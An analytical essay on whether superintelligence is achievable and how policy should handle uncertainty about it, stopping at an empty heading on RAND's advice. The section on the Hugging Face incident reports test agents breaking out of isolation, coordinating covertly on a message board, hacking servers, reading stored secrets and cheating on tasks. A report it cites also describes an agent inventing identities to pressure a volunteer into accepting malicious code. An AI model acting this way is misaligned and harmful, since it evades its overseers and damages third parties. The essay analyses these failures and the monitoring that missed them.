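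Unlike the alchemists, the companies can tell fairly quickly whether many of their ideas work. They have also changed methods before. *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, bases its case for the third premise on this record. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier programs at recognising images. Computers couldn't beat the best players at Go until AlphaGo did in 2016, and they were poor at conversation until GPT-3 and its successors. On this argument, researchers will probably get past any remaining obstacles too. Private investment in AI was also more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012.

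That record is accurate, but it includes only the obstacles that researchers have overcome. As of July 2025, the same page listed long-term memory and consistent planning as current weaknesses. Since then, agents have improved and can now carry out much longer tasks, which suggests that planning has improved, but they still can't learn a job over several months.

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, was famously wrong about what was feasible. In a speech in September 1933, he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He reasoned that if a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom.

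This story shows that experts shouldn't say "never", but it is a slightly misleading guide to how much effort helps. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Szilard then looked for an element that would sustain a chain reaction and failed to find one. The reaction he needed was nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in 1938 while looking for something else. After that, directed effort worked quickly, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later.

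The third premise therefore holds best when somebody already has a method that partly works and a way to measure progress. AI companies have both for verifiable tasks. For learning on the job, they may be where Szilard was in 1935, when he had a clear idea of what he wanted but no material that would do it. They have an advantage over him, though, because AI can carry out much of the search.

### Intent without known capability

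Security analysts have a rule for this sort of situation. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote it as a product:

$$\text{perceived threat} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

A threat requires both the ability and the intention to cause harm. France has nuclear weapons that could destroy London, but Londoners don't worry about them because France has no wish to use them. A man on a desert island may want to destroy London, but he isn't a threat because he has no means of doing it.

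Analysts often give capability more weight than intention, because a government can change its intentions overnight but needs years to build an army. With superintelligence, by contrast, the intention is fairly clear and the capability is unknown, so nearly all the uncertainty about the product of the two comes from capability. An agnostic should use her whole range of estimates for capability in the calculation, rather than assuming it is zero or picking whichever end of the range feels prudent.

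Analysts have also made the opposite mistake and treated intent as proof of capability. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. He had used chemical weapons before, and investigators later concluded that he wanted to rebuild his programmes once sanctions ended, but they found no stockpiles. People who argue that superintelligence must be close because so many rich companies want it make the same mistake.

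Singer's rule also assumes an opponent who means harm. OpenAI and Anthropic mean to build something useful, and a catastrophe would be a side effect, so the product must also include the chance that building superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. Suppose the agnostic puts that chance at 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying it by her estimate of 4 to 40 percent for superintelligence within ten years gives 0.4 to 20 percent. That range is far too wide to determine a policy, which also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and what would have to be given up to prevent it.

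When intent is clear but capability isn't, the obvious response is to investigate capability. Inspectors did this in Iraq, and METR has begun to do it at Anthropic. Both inspections are difficult because the people being inspected control much of the evidence. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can verify its promises. Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent without government backing, since they would either earn far less than the people they are checking or depend on the same funders for their pay.

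### Blame for a danger that may not exist

Suppose a company's leaders believe they may be building something catastrophic, but they are wrong because superintelligence turns out to be infeasible. Setting aside any harm the pursuit could do along the way, it is unclear whether the leaders are to blame for a danger that never existed.

Criminal law faces a similar puzzle with attempts that could not have succeeded. In the 1980s British customs officers caught Pyare Shivpuri with a powder that he believed was heroin or cannabis, but it was snuff or something equally harmless. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempted drug offence in 1986. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, courts would also judge the accused by the facts as he believed them to be. The code makes an exception for methods so hopeless that neither the act nor the person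 is dangerous, which might cover someone who tries to kill a neighbour with a curse.

So the impossibility of an act doesn't automatically excuse the person who attempted it. But Shivpuri intended the crime, and AI developers don't intend a catastrophe, so a closer comparison is reckless endangerment, which means putting other people in danger without intending to hurt them. Under the Model Penal Code, a court presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he believed it wasn't loaded. Similarly, believing that the tank was nearly empty wouldn't excuse Russell's driver.

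But taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. A surgeon who performs an operation with a one-in-four chance of killing the patient isn't reckless if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to it. Amodei's defence is similar. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are enormous, and that having a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer. If he is right, going ahead is less dangerous than holding back.

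This defence has two problems. First, unlike the surgeon's patient, the eight billion people who would share the risk were never asked for their consent. Second, the defence depends on a causal claim that may be false. Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic races, it induces others to race too, and nobody can rerun the past six years without Anthropic to find out which effect was larger.

Developers who believe their product may be catastrophic are therefore to blame if they go ahead without a good justification, even if the danger turns out to have been imaginary, because they gambled with other people's lives on what they believed were bad odds. They don't necessarily owe anyone compensation, which normally requires actual harm.

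If blame depends only on what developers believe, those who never think about the danger are blamed less than those who do. The law usually deals with this problem through negligence, a standard based on what a reasonable person in the same position would have known and done. Under that standard, a company can't escape blame by refusing to consider the danger.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

A California court may soon have to consider some of these questions. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

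The plaintiffs make heavy use of the companies' own warnings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they quote Altman's prediction in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and that in the meantime there would be "great companies". They also cite Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They call five practices unlawful:

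- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Under the second item, the attempt itself is the wrong, whether or not it succeeds. To stop a company from pursuing superintelligence on that ground, a judge would probably have to form some view of how dangerous the pursuit is. A judge could rule on the item about hacking while remaining agnostic about superintelligence, because the plaintiffs can point to incidents that have already happened.

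The nonprofits also have to show that the companies' conduct affects them. They say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threatened harms (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about a possible danger, which is relevant to fault, but much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Amodei's 25 percent is a personal estimate, and Altman's remark sounds at least half like a joke. But the companies can't easily use the investor theory to explain the warnings away, because a company that told a judge it had exaggerated the power of its technology would have to explain the exaggeration to prospective shareholders.

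If the plaintiffs won mainly because of the warnings, other executives would learn to keep quiet, and the public would lose one of its few sources of information about what insiders believe. Amodei himself says companies should be liable for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. A standard like that would be safer to apply because it doesn't depend on how candid a company has been.

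As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Other plaintiffs want narrower orders. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, so the same companies may face opposing claims in different courts.

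## Harm from the pursuit if superintelligence never comes

Someone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible can still object to trying to build it, because a false belief can change what people do. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence agencies knew that the Soviets had very few, but the United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, partly for other reasons.

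Belief in a decisive race could affect an AI company in a similar way. Suppose a safety measure takes two weeks and removes a 5 percent chance of doing $10 million of damage. The measure is worth $500,000, so an ordinary company would adopt it if the delay cost less than that. But suppose the managers think superintelligence is worth $10 trillion to whoever builds it first, and that a two-week delay lowers their chance of being first by a hundredth of a percentage point. They would then put the cost of the delay at $1 billion and skip the measure, whether or not anyone can build superintelligence.

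### Newport's argument

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, made this kind of argument in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as PBS reported. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Newport thinks they are wrong about the danger but that their beliefs are dangerous. His argument goes like this:

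- Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence.
- Many people at both companies believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race to build it.
- People who believe this care less about the damage they do along the way.
- So the pursuit is already doing harm, as the attack on Hugging Face shows.
- This harm is avoidable, because the companies could build useful products and follow ordinary safety rules.
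- Their beliefs will stop them from doing so, and someone outside has to intervene.

Newport is less certain about superintelligence than his title suggests. He writes that nobody knows whether such machines are possible and that, if they are, building them would require many more key innovations. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old Silicon Valley trope, which is too hasty now that METR has found faster progress at Anthropic.

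Newport's argument about carelessness doesn't depend on superintelligence being out of reach, because people can also be careless in a race for something achievable. He needs that premise only to conclude that the harm to fear is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". An agnostic can therefore accept what he says about carelessness and remain unsure about catastrophe.

The argument that belief in superintelligence makes developers careless is weaker. Someone who thinks her product could kill everyone has an unusually strong reason to be careful with it. Whether she becomes more or less careful depends on whether she fears making a mistake more than losing to a rival.

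Newport also concedes that commercial motives may have played a part. OpenAI was interested in selling shares to the public, and a good score on a hacking test would have helped show how powerful its model was. He says conversations with people connected to the companies persuaded him that futurist ideas drive much of their irresponsible behaviour, but readers can't check what those people told him.

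He had sounded more suspicious in June. In The New York Times' *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he wanted the government to "call the bluff" of companies that boast about how destructive their products could be. The two positions are compatible if the companies exaggerate what they have now but sincerely believe in what they are racing to build. Their spending and conduct suggest that they are at least sincere about the aim.

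### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Amodei cited the incident when he called for slower development.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and mostly alone, but they got onto the internet, set up an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the test. According to Kahn's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026), more than 1,200 agents coordinated through the board and more than 700 took part in the attack.

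Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board during the attack came from this group. A task in the group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

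Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called the incident the most severe activity of this kind that the company had found from its models.

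OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July and resumed testing, without its leaders understanding what the board was for. It also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI believes the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

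OpenAI has since moved its tests to more isolated environments and now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company is training agents to stop and report when a task looks impossible.

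People disagree about how well the monitoring will work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the attack, had to use AI models to read the enormous logs. Kahn reports that Greenblatt often found the models' analysis wrong or missing key details.

Newport compares the tests to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated, although some of its staff had already seen models get out of it. Somebody has to test whether models can hack, so the case for negligence rests mainly on those missed warnings.

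### The aim or the competition?

It is harder to show that the aim of superintelligence caused the negligence. Epidemiologists have a measure for this sort of question, the attributable fraction:

$$F = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the rate of harm with the suspected cause and $r_0$ is the rate without it. If companies that aim at superintelligence had five serious incidents a year, and otherwise similar companies without that aim had four, the aim would account for a fifth of the harm. Newport describes the harm that occurs with the aim ($r_1$) but says little about how much would occur without it ($r_0$).

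Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, provides a rough comparison. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise from the same month, which the institute ran 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

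The institute has no shares to sell and isn't trying to build superintelligence, yet it had switched off the safety filters and, unlike OpenAI, deliberately left internet access open. It said this had been common practice among testers. So an organisation can make this kind of mistake without believing in a race.

But the institute didn't make the models. By its count, Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. There were few runs, and some had faulty instructions, but the difference suggests that how a developer trains its models matters as well as how a tester contains them. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. If nobody corrected this because of the hurry to reach superintelligence, Newport's argument applies to the training, even if it doesn't explain the test.

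Ordinary competition is also a plausible motive. When ExploitGym's creators published results in May, Anthropic's best model had solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's 120, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI was behind its main rival, so it had good commercial reasons to want a better score. OpenAI itself says it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need. OpenAI (2026) also said that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This slightly favours Newport, because a good score wouldn't have helped to sell that model, though it could still have helped OpenAI to prepare the next one.

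The best evidence would be what managers wrote to each other in early July, when they decided to resume testing. They might have mentioned a rival's score, a launch date, the share offering or the race to superintelligence. It would also help to compare risk-taking across many projects. If the race for superintelligence makes the company careless, it should take the most risks in work that speeds up AI research, including work that no customer will see. If competition for customers is the cause, the company should take the most risks just before launches.

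Outsiders have seen little of this. METR and Redwood Research, the independent investigators, had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the prototype. OpenAI limited their investigation to the attack itself and had failed to keep about 10 percent of the logs. Alabama's attorney general has since sent the company a subpoena, which may produce more information.

The motive doesn't matter much to Hugging Face, but it matters to Newport's claim that the companies can't reform. Fines and lawsuits should work better on a company that is careless for the sake of money than on one that thinks it is saving the world. OpenAI's decision to pause training is some evidence against his claim, since a company that believes it is in a decisive race should resist a pause above all, though OpenAI made the decision only after an embarrassing public failure. On present evidence, common testing practice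 and rivalry explain the test at least as well as the aim of superintelligence does.

### Systems meant to do everything

Other critics think that the goal itself leads to unsafe engineering, even when nobody is in a hurry. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argue that nobody can build a system safely when its uses are undefined. Engineers normally decide what a product is for, test it for those uses and tell buyers not to use it for others, but they can't do this for a system that is supposed to do anything.

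If a system makes no serious errors in $n$ independent trials, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below $3/n$. A hospital that finds no serious errors in 3,000 discharge summaries written by an AI system can conclude that the rate is probably below 0.1 percent. But this holds only for summaries like the ones it checked, and doesn't show how well the same system drafts a will.

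The hospital did test a general system for one use, so Gebru and Torres go too far if they mean that nobody can test such systems at all. Their argument is stronger against a developer that sells one system for every purpose and leaves each buyer to find out where it fails. Developers can also test for particular dangers, such as hacking, but the Hugging Face attack shows that even this is difficult when agents can act in ways the testers didn't foresee.

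Gebru and Torres also trace the ambition to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics, through seven ideologies they call the "TESCREAL bundle". Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether that label is informative. The engineering argument doesn't depend on it, because people's reasons for building a system don't determine whether it can be tested or whether it is safe.

### One goal for a whole field

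Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list five other problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People assume that they agree on a goal because they use the same word for it.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't fail. A researcher can claim that a model has "imagination", for example, without checking whether it resembles the human ability.
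- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical ones.
- Money, luck and fashion decide which goals the field adopts, as when researchers chase top scores on benchmarks that say little about real use.
- Most of the people and disciplines that AGI would affect have no say in the goal, partly because few can afford the computing power.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that definition but not the one in OpenAI's charter, or the reverse.

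Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, and to let more people help choose them. They can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would help. But they think that people value AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term will attract hype however carefully researchers define it.

A precise definition of AGI would help more than Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow. Several of their complaints are about vagueness, and a measure like Goldfeder and colleagues' speed of learning would at least let people discover when their own claims were wrong. It wouldn't address the cost of computing power or who gets to choose the goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that pursuing AGI *aggravates* problems the field already had, but they don't estimate by how much. Researchers would probably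 chase benchmark scores even if they weren't pursuing AGI.

### Talk of inevitability

If superintelligence is bound to arrive, the only open questions are who will build it and when. Investors then have a reason to fund the leading companies, and governments have a reason to help those companies win instead of asking whether they should be trying to build it at all. Critics object that this reasoning treats the arrival of superintelligence as something to predict, when people can decide whether to build it.

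The objection is logically sound, because people don't build everything that is feasible. Cloning a person is probably feasible, but most countries that have considered it have banned it, and nobody is known to have done it. The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is therefore much stronger than the claim that it is possible, and an agnostic who can't affirm that it is possible has no grounds for accepting that it is inevitable.

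Gebru and Torres add that warnings of extinction serve the same interests, because a company can present itself as a safety organisation protecting humanity while it gains power and escapes blame for unsafe products. They make a similar complaint about describing AI systems as if they were people. That dispute came up again after the Hugging Face attack, when Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as the work of several "civilizations". Critics told him this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. Kahn accepts their point but thinks the metaphor helped the public understand what had happened.

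The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, warned that developers may come to believe their own marketing, and pointed out that AI can create serious policy problems without being superintelligent. One of its examples was self-driving cars, which it described as a huge investment that had yet to pay off, but Newport now counts them among AI's successes.

All this shows that AI companies can benefit from talk of inevitability and extinction. It doesn't show how much money or power they have gained from it, since companies with products this popular would have attracted investors anyway. Some of their statements also conflict with the claim of inevitability. After its agents misbehaved over the summer, Anthropic called for a lawful mechanism that would let companies slow down together, which would make little sense if nobody could influence the pace. A critic could answer that the leading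 companies would help write the rules and could shape them to their advantage.

### What the same pursuit has produced

A defender of the companies can point to the benefits. Google DeepMind, which was founded to build general AI, created AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. The 2026 proofs came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even Newport says millions of software developers use AI agents every day with few problems, and many of those agents run on these companies' models.

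But as with the harms, we have to ask how many of these benefits would have happened without the aim of superintelligence. Newport thinks that companies could produce tools like these while aiming only at useful products. That is plausible for AlphaFold, which does one well-defined job, but less plausible for the proofs, which came from general models that turned out to be good at mathematics among many other things. The benefits wouldn't excuse OpenAI's negligence in any case, because it could have produced proofs without ignoring its own alarms.

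### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

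In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the same newspaper style so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

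The table gives the effect of reading headlines about existential risk. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
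| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

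The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, but mostly did not change their views of immediate harm. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the critics would predict and which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Based on the published figures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the third experiment's result runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

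These experiments are good evidence that people don't have a fixed supply of worry about AI, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. A legislator who worries about two problems may also have time to write a law about only one. Nobody has run comparable tests of the critics' claims about money and power, which concern companies, funders and governments.

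### Why this is not an argument about extinction

None of this supports Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent. Newport argues from the assumption that superintelligence won't arrive, so his argument can't show that it would kill everyone. The argument does establish two harms, stolen data and compromised servers. The wider criticisms add bad science, untested products and too much power held by too few people.

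Systems weaker than superintelligence could do more harm than that. Kahn reports that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents suddenly disappeared, probably because OpenAI had ended their test runs without realising what the agents were doing. A similar attack on a hospital or an electricity grid could kill people. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, and it may be right, but an attack that ends when somebody switches off the test is much less dangerous than one that nobody can stop.

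The argument doesn't rule out a risk of extinction either. In a comment on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a safety researcher agreed with him that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that it isn't coming within five years, but strongly disagreed that this was a reason to stop talking about it. If language models fall short, researchers can look for something else. Anyone arguing for a risk of extinction has to either bring back the possibility of superintelligence, which Newport sets aside, or explain how machines much weaker than that could kill everyone.

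## How to choose policies without settling the question

Governments have to decide what to do about companies pursuing superintelligence before anyone knows whether those companies can succeed. Doing nothing is one of the options, and it can turn out badly too. Williams wants the possibility of superintelligence to weigh heavily in such decisions, and a standard rule from decision theory gives a way to work out how heavily. A measure is worth taking when

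$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that superintelligence arrives, $L$ is the expected loss if it does, $r$ is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and $C$ is what the measure costs. $L$ accounts for the chance that superintelligence turns out well, so an $L$ of 100 might mean a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000. The units don't matter as long as $L$ and $C$ use the same ones.

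Suppose $L$ is 100 and $r$ is 0.1, so that a measure saves 10 if superintelligence arrives. Dividing its cost by 10 gives the chance at which it breaks even. The last two columns show the expected gain at each end of the agnostic's range of 4 to 40 percent:

| Cost of the measure | Pays when the chance is above | Expected gain at 4% | Expected gain at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | +0.2 | +3.8 |
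| 0.5 | 5% | −0.1 | +3.5 |
| 5 | 50% | −4.6 | −1.0 |

The first measure is worth taking at every probability in her range, and the third at none. Whether the second is worth taking depends on the estimate, but wrongly skipping it would be much worse than wrongly taking it. Taking it when the chance is really 4 percent loses 0.1, while skipping it when the chance is really 40 percent gives up a gain of 3.5.

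Her range is about 8 to 48 percent when it includes the chance that AI finds a new method, and the second measure is worth its cost across that whole range. If a company then built an AI that could learn the accountant's job, there might be a reasonable case for even the third measure, which costs too much today.

### Pascal's mugging

This kind of reasoning has a well-known problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later wrote a short dialogue about. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, but he promises something worth $10^{20}$ wallets, so the expected value of paying him is 100,000 wallets. If you become more doubtful, he can promise more. Anyone who strictly maximizes expected value hands over the wallet, and will do the same for any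 other stranger who promises enough.

Some philosophers would limit how much any single outcome can count. Others would ignore chances below some cut-off, such as one in a million. Both proposals have awkward consequences, but neither would require anyone to ignore a 4 percent chance. Homeowners insure against fire, even though the chance of one in any given year is much lower than that.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make a similar comparison in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and that the nuclear industry and many other fields adopt strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely. An agnostic can't adopt the 10 percent as it stands, because respondents to one of the surveys they cite were told to assume that AI can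 already outperform humans at every task. Multiplying the 10 percent by her own probability that such AI will arrive gives a risk of roughly 0.4 to 4 percent, which is still far higher than the mugger's odds.

Pascal's mugging can still arise through the other two numbers, $L$ and $r$. If $L$ counts the trillions of people who might live in the distant future, almost any measure passes at almost any $p$, so the rule no longer helps choose between measures. One safeguard is to check whether a measure still passes when $L$ counts only people alive today. $r$ may be tiny for one person who writes a letter to a legislator, but it needn't be for a government that licenses AI models.

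### Invented numbers

A critic can also object that all these numbers are invented. The objection still applies when the chance is several percent, and people may know less about some of the other numbers than about $p$. Suppose the loss could be anywhere from 30 to 300, and the share prevented anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. Even the cheapest measure, which costs 0.2, then breaks even at a value of $p$ somewhere between 0.3 and 33 percent, so it is no longer clearly worth its cost across the agnostic's range.

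Anyone who rejects the measure is implicitly assuming that $p \times r \times L$ is small, so refusing to use numbers doesn't solve the problem. But the critic is right that forecasts of arrival dates supply only one of the three factors. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of a 20 percent chance gives little indication of whether any particular action would change it. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how capabilities would develop under different diplomatic or investment policies. The answers would at least help estimate $r$.

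The case for a measure depends least on invented numbers when the measure is useful even without superintelligence. Suppose a monitoring requirement costs 0.5 but prevents 0.4 of ordinary damage, such as break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Its net cost is then 0.1, and its break-even chance drops from 5 percent to 1 percent. If it prevented more than 0.5 of ordinary damage, it would be worth having even if superintelligence were impossible.

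### What precaution costs

The cost $C$ has to include everything we give up by adopting a measure, even the inventions that researchers never pursue, which nobody can count. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favour big companies over start-ups, limits on open-source models that leave power with a few laboratories, and rules that hamper the use of AI for defence. They also warn that people can defend almost any amount of spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

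The risk of concentrating power can by itself change whether a measure is worth taking. Suppose a measure has a 1 percent chance of helping a small group gain lasting control over everyone else, and that this would also be a loss of 100. That raises the measure's expected harm from 0.5 to 1.5, so it is worth taking only if the chance of superintelligence is above 15 percent. Unlike the Pascal's mugging objection, this one still applies fully when that chance is several percent, because the measure can harm people even if superintelligence never arrives.

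Preparing for superintelligence also takes attention away from other problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) argued that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time and money on more urgent harms, because resources were limited and superintelligence seemed remote. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That claim is out of date now that OpenAI has its automated research intern. The point about scarce resources still stands, but some work may help with both current harms and superintelligence. Brookings itself suggested that studying the misbehaviour of today's models might provide clues about controlling much more capable ones.

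### Rules that need no probabilities

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under *maximin*, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a measure would save 10 if superintelligence arrives and nothing otherwise. An agnostic who skips it could regret losing 10 minus its cost, while one who takes it could regret only its cost. Under minimax regret, she should therefore take it if it costs less than 5.

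She can also apply a rule to her range instead of ignoring probabilities completely. This table shows the most that each rule would let her pay for the same measure:

| Rule | Highest acceptable cost | Equivalent to assuming a chance of |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 10 | 100% |
| Minimax regret with no probabilities | 5 | 50% |
| Trust the highest estimate in the range | 4 | 40% |
| Minimax regret across the range | 2.2 | 22% |
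| Act only if the whole range agrees | 0.4 | 4% |

In this simple case, following any of the rules leads to the same choice as assuming some particular probability. A person who adopts maximin because she doesn't want to make up a number acts as though superintelligence were certain. Using minimax regret across the range is equivalent to assuming the midpoint, 22 percent, which the agnostic had no grounds to report as her estimate. She can still act on that figure, but she should defend it as a decision about how to weigh two kinds of mistake.

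The best-known precautionary rule in international politics is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this rule, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This suits an agnostic, because the lack of proof that superintelligence is feasible would not justify delay. But deciding whether a measure is cost-effective still requires comparing its costs and benefits, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

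Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these versions, taken literally, forbid precaution too, since regulation also carries risks that nobody has ruled out. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers by limiting maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, to cases that meet three conditions. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about the gains they would give up, and the alternatives must include an outcome they can't accept.

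*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes a case that fits Gardiner's conditions quite well. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of the normal ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could spread unchecked and wipe out many species. Some of the scientists who were working towards mirror life published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work before anyone knew whether such bacteria could be made. They seem to have lost little by stopping, except the chance to satisfy their curiosity.

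Superintelligence arguably meets the first and third conditions, but many people care a great deal about the gains. Its supporters expect cures for diseases and enormous wealth. A maximin argument for stopping therefore needs the further claim that narrower AI systems could provide most of those benefits.

### RAND's advice

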